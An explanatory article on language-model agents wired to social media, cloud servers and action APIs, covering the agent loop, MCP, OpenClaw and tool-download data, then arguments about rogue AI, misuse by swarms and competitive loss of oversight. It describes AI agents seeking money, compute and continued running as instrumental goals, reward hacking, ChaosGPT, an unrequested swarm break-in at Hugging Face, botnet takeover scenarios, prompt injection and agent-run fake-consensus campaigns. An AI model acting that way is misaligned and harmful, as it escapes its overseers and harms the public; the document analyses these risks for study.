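# Language models connected to social media, cloud computing and action-taking APIs: the risk of autonomous systems with large leverage over the world

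## What is being connected, and what leverage means here

A large language model (LLM) is a program that only takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. If someone asks a chatbot for a letter appealing a parking fine, the letter changes nothing until that person sends it. Since 2023, developers have joined language models to other software, so that a model's output can send the letter, pay the fine or post a complaint about the council. The three most important kinds of connection are social media accounts, rented computers in data centres (cloud computing), and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program can use another to do something, such as post a message or make a payment. A connected system is a program, or a group of programs, that lets a language model act through all three. People who study such systems disagree about how dangerous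 they are, and much of the disagreement is about what the connections add and how much a person still has to do.

### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again until it judges a task done. The model never touches the outside world directly. An ordinary program around it, the runtime, does that, and the two take turns:

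1. The runtime puts together a text for the model. It contains standing instructions, the user's request, any notes from earlier work, and a list of tools with a short description of each.
2. The model reads this text and produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool. The request has a fixed form: the name of the tool and the inputs for it, say an address and the body of an email.
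3. The runtime checks that the request has the right form and runs the tool.
4. The result, which may be a web page, a receipt or an error message, goes back into the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, or when the runtime cuts it off.

Developers of quite different products describe this same cycle. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, presents it as reasoning, selecting a tool, executing it, and reasoning again.

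A tool is any function an agent may call, usually through an API. Some tools only read information, such as a web page or a price, while others change something. Tool results return to the model as text alongside its instructions, which makes it vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection, where an agent treats a stranger's text in a page, message or file as an instruction and obeys it against its user's wishes.

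At first, developers had to write a separate connector for nearly every pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024, removed much of that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares it to a universal plug. Someone wraps a calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a web browser in a small program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then use it. One server usually offers several tools.

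The idea of letting models call other programs is simple and older than the standard. Lazar (2024), a philosopher at the Australian National University, explains in *Frontier AI Ethics* that people already use text to write programs that make API calls, and that language models are very good at reproducing what people do with text. Developers could therefore train a model to recognise when a call would help, evaluate the response and try again. The public first got programs that ran this kind of loop in spring 2023. One of them, the open-source Auto-GPT, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop towards whatever goal the user typed in. An anonymous user soon gave a copy the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. It could search the web, read and write files, start further agents and post to a Twitter account. It looked up nuclear weapons, started a second agent to help and posted hostile tweets.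 Despite the scale of its goal, it produced nothing beyond the tweets, and Twitter suspended the account.

Lazar counted Auto-GPT among the "proofs-of-concept". He judged that the models of early 2024 could not plan well enough to work reliably without supervision where the stakes were high, though he expected highly autonomous agents in the near to medium term. He also gave an early reason for concern that does not depend on agents having wild goals. Developers had made chatbots well behaved largely by having people, or other models, rate pieces of text and then training the model towards the better-rated ones. This works when the system produces only text, because the raters see exactly the behaviour they want to shape. An agent also takes actions, so its mistakes can do more harm, and nobody can be sure that training on rated text carries over to what it does.

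### What each connection adds

A social media account gives an agent an audience and an identity. The identity matters because it lasts. The account has a name, a history and followers, and people reply to it. The agent receives their replies as new information, so it can ask the public a question and adjust to the answers.

Cloud computing lets an agent run continuously and in many copies. Anyone who can start one agent on a rented server can start fifty, for as long as the money lasts. Copies of one model are not independent, however. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, the study behind the institute's summary, points out that a fault in a widely used model affects every agent built on it.

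Action-taking APIs let an agent pay an invoice, submit a form to a public office, change a website's code or message a customer. Some actions are much easier to undo than others. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final.

A harmless task shows what social media, cloud computing and action-taking APIs give an agent together. Suppose a volunteer runs a repair café, where neighbours bring broken things to mend. On Monday evening she tells an agent to arrange a bicycle repair morning for forty people on the Saturday of the following week, and to spend no more than £60. A chatbot would write her a poster. With only a social media account, the agent could post the poster and answer questions, but it would stop when she shut her laptop. With only a rented server, it could work on drafts all night, but nobody would read them. With only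 booking and payment tools, it could reserve the hall she named.

With all three connections, the agent posts the notice on Monday. At two in the morning, while the volunteer is asleep, someone asks whether the hall has step-free access. The agent looks up the hall, finds that it has a flight of stairs, writes to a second hall, gets an automatic confirmation, pays a £45 deposit, changes the address on the sign-up form, posts a correction and messages the eleven people who have already signed up. Software has been able to do each of these steps for years. Combining the connections means a stranger's question can lead to a payment and a change of plan without a person carrying anything from one step to the next. If the second hall's calendar was out of date, the agent will have spent the deposit and given eleven people the wrong address before the volunteer wakes up.

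### Leverage, semi-autonomy and permission

Leverage is how much a system changes in the world relative to the human effort and attention spent directing it. If the volunteer would have needed six hours to arrange the morning herself but needed two minutes to instruct the agent, using the agent gave her 180 times the leverage. A larger audience, more copies and more powerful tools increase leverage by letting a system change more. Running continuously without supervision increases it by reducing the effort and attention people spend.

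A high ratio does not by itself make a system important. An agent that renames one photograph a day, unwatched, for a year has high leverage, but its effects are trivial. Worries about large leverage over the world concern systems with both a high ratio and large effects. Time spent checking also counts as attention. If the volunteer reads every message before it goes out, she regains control but loses much of the time the agent was saving her. Every approval step, a point at which a person must agree before an action takes effect, involves this trade-off.

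Simpler software also has leverage. For example, a mailing program can send one letter to a hundred thousand addresses. But it only repeats what its author wrote, and it could not have answered the question about the stairs.

Most connected systems are semi-autonomous, meaning they can carry out many steps alone while a person still sets the goal or can step in. Stein distinguishes three things that people often group together as "autonomy". The first is autonomy proper, the ability to proceed without further direction, which depends on how someone has configured the system. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can stop for confirmation or carry out a long series of actions from one prompt. The second is the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, which depends on the underlying model and its memory. The third is the agent's action space, the set of things it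 can do in the world, which depends on its tools. A survey of practitioners that Stein cites found that 68% deploy agents restrictively, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

What an agent can do, what it is allowed to do and what it does are separate questions. "Permission" covers both of the first two, which often differ. Suppose the volunteer's card has a limit of £500, the agent is told to spend no more than £60, and it spends £45. Unless software enforces the £60 limit, only the model's obedience to its instructions keeps the agent from exceeding it. Technical access is also harder to survey than it looks. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code and holds the right access token. Removing only the Drive tool changes very little. A list of tools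 is evidence of what an agent can do and a policy is evidence of what it may do, but only a record of its actions is evidence of what it did.

### OpenClaw as a worked example

A concrete example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. By early March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) dates the mainstream arrival of persistent personal agents to those months and finds that these products combine tools, a link to messaging apps, and memory that lasts from one session to the next. Moltbook, a social network meant for such agents, opened in January 2026.

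*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into five parts: a gateway, a runtime, a layer of tools, add-on skills, and stored sessions. The owner writes to the agent on WhatsApp or Telegram. The gateway, a program that runs all the time on her own machine or a rented one, receives the message and passes it to the right conversation. The runtime then goes through the loop. OpenClaw's technical documentation page *Agent loop* lists the stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (sending out output as it appears) and persistence (saving the record). The language model itself usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

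According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), OpenClaw can send and receive messages on more than twenty services and has its own web browser. Once the owner has logged it in to a website, the agent can act there in her name, even if the site offers no API for doing so.

Memory is a set of plain text files, with one for the owner's preferences, another for long-term facts and decisions, and others for daily notes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model remembers only what the program saves to disk. The owner can therefore read the files to see what the agent will remember. But Bau Lab's guide *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent can edit them too. A false statement that gets into the long-term file will be there at the start of the next session.

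Skills extend what the agent can do. Each is a folder of written instructions for some kind of task, sometimes with code attached. Outside developers can publish their own, and OpenClaw's public marketplace had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026). An owner who installs a skill adds a third party's instructions to the text that guides the model. Jin and colleagues therefore treat skills as one of the places where trust can fail.

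The timer is probably the agent's biggest difference from a chatbot. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a standard setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which by default starts the agent every 30 minutes without any message from the owner. Owners can edit or delete the job, but if they leave it alone, the agent can go through their mail or calendar and write to them first. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a small rented server or an old desktop computer for owners who want the agent always on. A private individual who gives the agent a server, a social media login and a payment tool has a connected system.

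The owner largely decides how much supervision such a system gets. OpenClaw lets an add-on inspect each tool request and block it before it runs, so an owner can enforce a spending limit in software. Without such a check, the limit may exist only in the agent's instructions.

### What tools developers give to agents

OpenClaw is only one product. The broadest evidence so far comes from Stein's study of 177,436 tools, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, projects with no stars and entries that were not MCP servers left 19,388. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted their tools into those that read (perception), analyse (reasoning) or change something outside the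 agent (action). Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Stein estimated use from download counts in the two main public libraries of software packages for such servers. The counts covered 3,854 of the servers and 42,498 of the tools.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
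|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Most of the tools people download can take actions, even though about half of the tools developers publish can only read. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. (A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's summary gives the starting share as 24%.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

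These figures are based on downloads, which show that a tool was installed but not whether an agent ever called it. They leave out servers that companies host remotely and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a server with nine tools that act and one that reads adds nine to the count for action and one to the count for reading. Some of the rise may come from a few popular servers with mostly action tools. The 65% is a share of installations, and the share of agents' behaviour that consists of actions could be quite different.

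Most of what agents do with these tools is also mundane, such as editing a file. Tools for software development and other IT work make up 67% of those published, and servers devoted mainly to such work account for 90% of downloads. But people are increasingly choosing general-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser or a whole computer, which let an agent do much of what a person could do there, rather than one thing with one service. These tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. Stein argues that this generality makes oversight harder, because a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use and an obvious risk, while a browser can fetch a necessary file or a piece of malware. Payment tools are still few, but their number is growing quickly. Stein found 47 servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in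 February 2026, with a marked concentration in cryptocurrency.

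## Three arguments that such systems are dangerous

People who think connected systems are dangerous have different reasons. Some expect an agent to act against its owner's wishes. Others worry more about an agent that obeys, because its owner may be dangerous. A third group expects harm even when agents work properly and owners mean well, because competition can push organisations to hand over more decisions than any of them would have chosen to. These arguments have different premises, so evidence that refutes one may not weaken the others.

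### The system itself becomes the actor

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), set out this argument as a chain of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He calls an AI system potentially rogue if it is autonomous and could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. He did not think that any such system existed when he wrote. The language models of the time had little or no agency, in his view, but Auto-GPT had shown that a programmer could turn one into something that pursues goals. Applied to connected systems, his reasoning runs as follows:

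1. Brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person does.
2. Such a computer would go on to surpass people, because it could copy itself onto every machine it had access to and pool what the copies learned.
3. People will give such systems goals and let them act without approving each step.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings. For a connected system that means money, accounts and computing, so it will seek them.
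5. The goal it pursues will differ from the one its makers intended, and it will pursue that goal persistently enough to override their objections. (The argument depends most on this premise.)
6. A system that is more capable than people, and that holds these resources, can do catastrophic harm before anyone stops it.

Bengio regards the claim about brains as close to settled among scientists. Rejecting it requires believing either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that computation alone cannot produce it. His case for machines overtaking people rests on their advantages in copying, memory and bandwidth, and on the far greater power they can draw. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips used to train language models draws about a million watts. In a follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that many experts think superhuman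 abilities could arrive within a few years, though they could also take decades.

An agent can seek money, accounts and computing power without any ill will, because they help it reach its goal. Suppose the volunteer who runs the repair café tells her agent to fill forty places every month from now on. More money would buy more advertising, a few extra social media accounts could praise the event, and a second server would keep the agent running if the first one failed. Staying switched on also helps, since the agent cannot fill places when it isn't running. The volunteer asked for none of these things, but each makes filling the forty places a little more likely. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals, and they worry that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. An agent that trades shares or designs bridges would also do better with more computing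 power and no interruptions.

Without connections, a system could have such aims but no means of acting on them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes such connections in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. This system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including internet access and control of a mouse and keyboard. Bengio argues that a rogue system would not need a robot body, because it could exploit security weaknesses in other computers or manipulate people with the text, images and sound it generates.

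Bengio describes several ways a system could end up with the wrong goal. Its instructions may be unclear. For example, an AI asked to fix climate change, without being told what counts as harm, might design a virus that kills much of the population because people are the main obstacle to the goal. A military agent told to destroy an enemy's computer networks may conclude that it first needs more data and experience, and may treat people as obstacles to getting them. A system may also find a way to cheat on the measure its makers use to reward it. Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasant current into its own brain, and kept pressing until it died of hunger or thirst. An AI that found a similar way to reward itself might care mainly about protecting its access to that reward, and give little weight to its makers' other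 instructions.

Bengio argues that nobody has yet worked out how to give AI systems the right goals, though he accepts that engineers may learn to do so. He adds that a slight error in those goals matters more as the gap in power between the system and its makers grows. An assistant with slightly wrong priorities would cause much larger problems managing a bank than managing one person's calendar.

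But a wrong goal is dangerous only if the system sticks to it. An agent with weak and shifting tendencies might waste its owner's money and then stop, whereas one that pursues a single aim for months could accumulate resources and work around anyone who objected. Amodei has called it a "hidden assumption" of arguments like Bengio's that an AI would fix on one coherent, narrow goal. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *on the adolescence of technology*, objected that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. On this view, the AI's behaviour would be single-minded however mathematically complicated its goal was. This is a claim about very capable systems, and people who study present-day agents can test only part of it, by checking whether those agents stay within what their users asked for.

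Bengio's steps also leave out that people facing a rogue system would be better equipped than in 2023. They would have capable AI systems of their own, which the rogue system would have to get past to do catastrophic harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. But defenders with equally good systems could still lose, because they have to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one.

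Amodei also makes a version of the argument that applies to AI far less capable than superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns about swarms, large groups of agents that work together. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei is concerned that the agents were already badly misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not want, and that only their limited ability kept the harm down. He believes that ability has been growing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. He puts the possible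 damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The 6-to-12-month range corresponds to March to September 2027. Amodei presented the forecast as a worry and gave no probability. His argument differs from Bengio's in that the swarm has to be good at breaking into computers and coordinating its copies, but not smarter than all of humanity. Each machine it captures gives it more computing power for the next attempt. The forecast assumes that models become more skilled while their misalignment stays about as bad as it was in July. Amodei thinks that can change, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become dangerously capable could greatly reduce the risk.

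Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that some security experts think the forecast takeover might not be feasible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the doubts to the internet's fragmented infrastructure and the resources that such a botnet would need. These are good reasons to doubt that a swarm could take over everything, but they do less to rule out very expensive damage. IBTimes UK also pointed out that banks, airlines and cloud services rely on a small number of widely used providers, so disrupting a few of those would be enough to cause such damage.

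### The system multiplies whoever directs it

An agent that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants something terrible. This argument needs no rogue goals and no superhuman intelligence:

1. Some people, companies and governments want to deceive or control others on a large scale.
2. Until now they have needed many helpers, who cost money and may refuse, resign or talk.
3. Agents can do much of the helpers' work, including holding conversations, keeping up false identities and adjusting to replies.
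4. Agents cost far less than people, and their owner can run as many copies as the budget allows.
5. The work succeeds, in that the people and institutions on the receiving end change what they believe or do. (This premise carries the most weight.)
6. A handful of people can therefore have the influence of a large organisation, without the restraint that a large organisation's own members impose on it.

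The more people a secret campaign needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it, and AI agents weaken this restraint. Suppose a campaign needs 500 people to run false accounts, and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, through conscience, carelessness or a quarrel about pay. If they act independently, the chance that all 500 keep the secret for a year is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If five people direct agents that do the same work, the chance rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The 1% is invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but whatever the exact number, replacing people with agents leaves fewer who might go to a journalist.

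Besides keeping their plans secret, organisers of something cruel have always had to find people willing to do it, and the more people they needed, the more they had to pay, frighten or deceive them. Some of those people would do the work badly on purpose. Agents remove most of these obstacles, though they can bring a new one, because developers train many models to refuse harmful requests. But copies of one model share its faults, so a wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on all 500.

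Model providers can also monitor how customers use their models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. So some restraint remains, but it depends on a few suppliers instead of hundreds of employees. This restraint disappears if the organisers use their own machines to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* describes a related worry, based on Anthropic's findings, that more capable models could dramatically reduce the expertise, manpower and time that harmful operations require.

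In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to politics. Their large group of researchers and public figures includes the journalist Maria Ressa and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang. They describe swarms that can efficiently coordinate without detailed instructions, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. They also argue that the techniques developers use to improve a model's reasoning can make its falsehoods more convincing.

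Agents that run social media accounts can fabricate consensus without lying about the issue itself. Suppose a town is about to decide whether to close a street beside a school to cars. Months earlier, thirty accounts run by agents joined the local groups for gardening, lost pets and second-hand furniture, where they were friendly and sometimes useful. When the closure comes up, twenty of them oppose it, each for a different reason and in a different style, and a few pretend to be persuaded. Even if everything they say about traffic is true, they misrepresent how many neighbours object, and people who would have supported the closure may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Older automated accounts could post the same message a thousand times, but they could not take part in months of ordinary conversation beforehand.

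Schroeder and colleagues say that the eventual effect of such swarms is not predetermined. This caution is reasonable, because someone who can run the thirty accounts may still fail to change the council's decision. Residents may ignore strangers online, and councillors may give more weight to people who turn up in person.

In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, University of Cambridge researchers Chaudhary and Penn (2024) worry most about a different group, the technology companies that put language models between people and the rest of the internet, often with advertising as their business. They write that the models "prompt *back*", meaning that a user types a request and the reply steers what the user thinks of next. They describe four places where this can happen.

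Models can fill the whole information environment with text that takes little effort to produce. Chaudhary and Penn's example is a system by John Nay that searches bills in the US Congress for ones that affect a given company and drafts a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes in the company's favour. In the narrower setting of a private conversation, a chatbot can take on a personality that the user is likely to trust. Campaign designers can also test a campaign beforehand on "silicon subjects", people a model simulates from a description of their age, views and background. They can also put many simulated people together and watch how an idea spreads. One simulation that Chaudhary and Penn cite had 25 agents, and another study observed 31,764 on a social network built for chatbots.

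Chaudhary and Penn see the danger in combining these techniques. A campaign could try a thousand messages on a simulated population, send the best one to real people through a trusted persona, learn from the replies and try again. As a proof of concept, they point to Cicero, a system Meta announced in 2022. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, at the level of a human player. One part, which Meta called a strategic reasoning module, chose a plan, and a fairly small language model wrote messages to the other players that served the plan. Chaudhary and Penn think the same design could be used to sell a product or win a vote. They expect the control to be so subtle that people would experience it as their own choice.

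Their figures support the premise about cheap labour. They cite a 2023 study in which Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott used a language model to repeat an earlier project, where people had coded 935 political advertisements at a cost of $565.20. The model did the work for $18.46 in less than two minutes, and its results agreed better with expert ratings. An early set of simulated survey respondents cost $29. However, these are prices for reading advertisements and imitating respondents, and neither project changed anybody's mind. The simulations also have known faults. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to answer opinion questions as if they had one correct answer. Chaudhary and Penn reply that companies and campaigns will use such tools even if they are inaccurate, because they are so cheap. That is plausible, but it shows only that manipulation will be common, not that it will work well enough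 to give anyone power.

In the most extreme version of the argument, a single person could cause the catastrophe. Bengio asks what happens once instructions for building a rogue system are public. Some people would like to destroy humanity, or a large part of it, but they are rare and usually lack the means, which has protected everyone else. A nuclear weapon takes huge amounts of money and expertise to build, and a single one destroys only a city or a region. Someone with a sufficiently capable AI could state the goal in ordinary language. ChaosGPT's owner did this in 2023, but the model was not capable enough to achieve it. This version of the argument depends on how capable the systems become and how many people can get one, rather than on changing people's minds.

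### No single agent or owner is at fault

The last argument can grant that the agents follow instructions and that their owners want nothing terrible. It starts from competition:

1. Organisations compete for customers, money and security.
2. An organisation whose agents act without waiting for a person is faster and cheaper than one that keeps approval steps.
3. Its rivals copy it or lose ground, so autonomy spreads whatever the people involved would prefer.
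4. Organisations pursue measurable substitutes for what society wants from them, such as profit within the law. The people who work in them limit the damage, because they can notice it and refuse to take part. Handing their work to agents removes that limit.
5. No organisation can stop alone without a rival taking its place, and no government or group of organisations restores human control in time. (If this premise fails, so does the argument.)
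6. Decisions that matter to everyone therefore end up in a process that nobody chose and nobody can steer or stop.

Bengio supplies most of these steps in passages on evolution and corporations. He sees in technology the same process that operates in nature, where small random changes and competition produced creatures that nobody designed. Thousands or even millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems and their instructions, and others copy whatever performs best. Systems that can act alone learn faster because they can seek out the information they need, so he expects this selection to favour autonomy. This can happen even if no company sets out to build an autonomous system.

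Competition may push even well-intentioned firms to remove human oversight. Suppose two haulage firms use agents to bid for contracts, and each employs a dispatcher who has to approve every bid. With both dispatchers in place, each firm makes £10 million a year. If only one firm drops the approval step, its agent answers customers in seconds and it makes £14 million, while the slower firm makes £4 million. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, mistakes become more common, and each makes £7 million. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by dropping the step (£14 million instead of £10 million, or £7 million instead of £4 million). Both firms therefore drop it, and each makes £3 million a year less than if both had kept it.

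This could extend along a supply chain. A supermarket's agent might order food, hauliers' agents bid to carry it, an insurer's agent price each journey, and a bank's agent lend against the expected sales. Each company could still switch off its own agent, but no single switch would turn off the whole system. If the supermarket switched off its agent, its shelves would empty within days, because it would have no human buyers left and its suppliers would have no one to answer a buyer's call.

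Bengio uses a comparison with corporations to explain why such a process could do harm as well as be hard to stop. Society wants companies to provide useful things without hurting people, he says, but it is difficult to make a company follow such a vague instruction. Companies can follow an instruction to maximise profit within the law, but they find the gaps between that and what society wants. Some pollute and pay the fine because it is smaller than the profit. They also lobby to influence the rules meant to restrain them, which Bengio compares to the animal with its lever. He asks readers to imagine something like a corporation that is smarter than any existing one and can act without human employees. Today, a company that wants to dump waste needs someone to drive the truck, and the driver may object.

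AI companies are themselves an example of this race. Joe Benton, who used to work on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that many people he knows in safety research feel their companies are trapped: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm (quoted in the Los Angeles Times). This is one man's account of his colleagues, but a company that shared this belief would carry on despite the risk, as expected in a race.

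Competition can also reward caution, however. Amodei calls this a race to the top. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The mechanism could still work, provided recruits or customers can see which company is being careful. They can probably see whether a company publishes its safety tests, but hardly any customer of a haulage firm knows whether a person approved the bid.

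Bengio's own examples of corporate harm partly answer the argument, because they show that societies have regained control of processes no single company could have stopped. Monopolies did damage until governments passed antitrust laws, and industrial pollution killed people until environmental laws reduced it. A defender of the argument therefore has to claim that agents will spread faster than legislators can respond, or that they will weaken the response. Nay's lobbying system suggests how agents could weaken it. If companies' agents write to legislators about every relevant bill, companies will also compete through the legislative process that is meant to correct them.

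### Culprits, speed and remedies

In all three arguments, the main safeguard used to be that large undertakings needed many people. An owner had to carry out or approve a program's suggestions, conspirators had to recruit helpers, and a company had to hire workers. These people were slow and expensive, and they sometimes refused. Connected systems are attractive because they reduce the need for such people, which is also why they cause concern.

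The arguments differ on who or what is to blame, how quickly harm arrives and what to do about it.

| | The system becomes the actor | The system multiplies its director | No one is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | A system with the wrong goal, and the developers who released it | The person, company or government that gives the orders | Competition between organisations |
| Speed | Sudden, once systems are capable enough | From one quick attack to years of gradual influence | Slow, through many small and reasonable steps |
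| Remedy | Limit autonomy, and slow development until alignment catches up | Keep dangerous people from using the systems, expose their campaigns and restrain powerful companies | Rules that bind all competitors at once |

In 2023 Bengio proposed guarding against systems with wrong goals of their own by banning autonomy for powerful AI, by which he meant systems more capable than GPT-4. He would still have allowed AI that only builds a scientific understanding of the world and takes no actions. The strongest agents now on sale are well beyond GPT-4's abilities. Amodei thinks that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable. His September essay proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators with the access of an employee inside every leading AI company, getting companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and then trying to bring in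 authoritarian governments. In November he outlined legislation with five elements. Risk assessments and testing with audits concern individual models. The other three are embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced systems.

These proposals would also help with a race that nobody chose. Both hauliers would gain from a binding promise to keep their dispatchers, if each could check that the other was keeping it. Amodei's evaluators are meant to allow that kind of checking among AI companies. But his plan covers the companies that build the models, and a haulier that removes its dispatcher is only a customer, so competition among the millions of organisations that use agents would need separate rules.

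A remedy for one danger can make another worse. The Los Angeles Times notes that American companies might need antitrust exemptions before they could coordinate as Amodei suggests. People who fear a rogue swarm may accept this, but those persuaded by Chaudhary and Penn will worry about letting a handful of firms that already stand between people and their information act together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

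Bengio rejects the idea of a world government that watches everyone all the time, which he notes some people have considered. It might seem the surest protection if a single person with a rogue system could destroy humanity, but he doubts that it would even prevent rogue AI. A government that controlled both political power and a centralised AI would probably put staying in power ahead of human rights and the job it was set up to do.

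## The argument that their power is overstated

Sceptics doubt that connected systems can get as much done as people who fear them assume. Some argue that institutions and ordinary security hold back even a very able model. Others point out that agents' mistakes add up over a long task, or that people have little attention to spare for what agents publish.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the first argument. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the world through the same slow process as earlier inventions, with people in control throughout.

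People who make this argument distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it is in a position to change. They argue that a connected system has only as much power as people and institutions give it. The repair café volunteer's agent can pay for things because she gave it a card with a £500 limit. If the developer swaps in a model that plans ten times better, the limit will still be £500, and the bank, the hall's owner and the council will still make their own decisions.

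But an agent can also use its capabilities to gain power. A more persuasive agent might talk the bank into raising the limit, and one better at breaking into computers might use somebody else's account. Sceptics can fairly point out that the Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but it shows that withholding permission restrains a system only while it lacks the skill or the inclination to get round the restriction.

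The second part of their case is that adoption takes time. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Then a few individuals start making simple apps with it, and much later people change how they work to suit it. He sees a "big gap between models and products", and tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Where mistakes can cost lives, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators set the pace. Their May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, adds that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Bengio's argument depends on such a threshold, since he expects catastrophe once a system is more capable than the people who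 might stop it.

Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own hasty purchases, but much less from agents that other people run. A fraudster can use an agent without an institution's approval, and his victims don't have to adopt anything. Individuals can also adopt tools quickly, as the steep rise in downloads suggests, and AI companies move faster still. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

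Such use may be speeding up invention itself. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Even if METR is right, a sceptic can reply that hospitals and courts will not adopt better models any sooner. That is a good reply to someone who expects AI to transform the economy next year, but it is weaker against Amodei, because the swarm he describes would act without anyone having to adopt it.

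The third part of the case concerns control. According to a course page at Aalborg University, the essay holds that existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. For a connected system, that would include fraud checks, backups and limits on what any one account can do. This approach is compatible with strict rules on the agents people already use. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

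### How errors add up

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, every step has to work, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% a step, the probability rises to about 82%, but over 100 steps it falls to about 37%.

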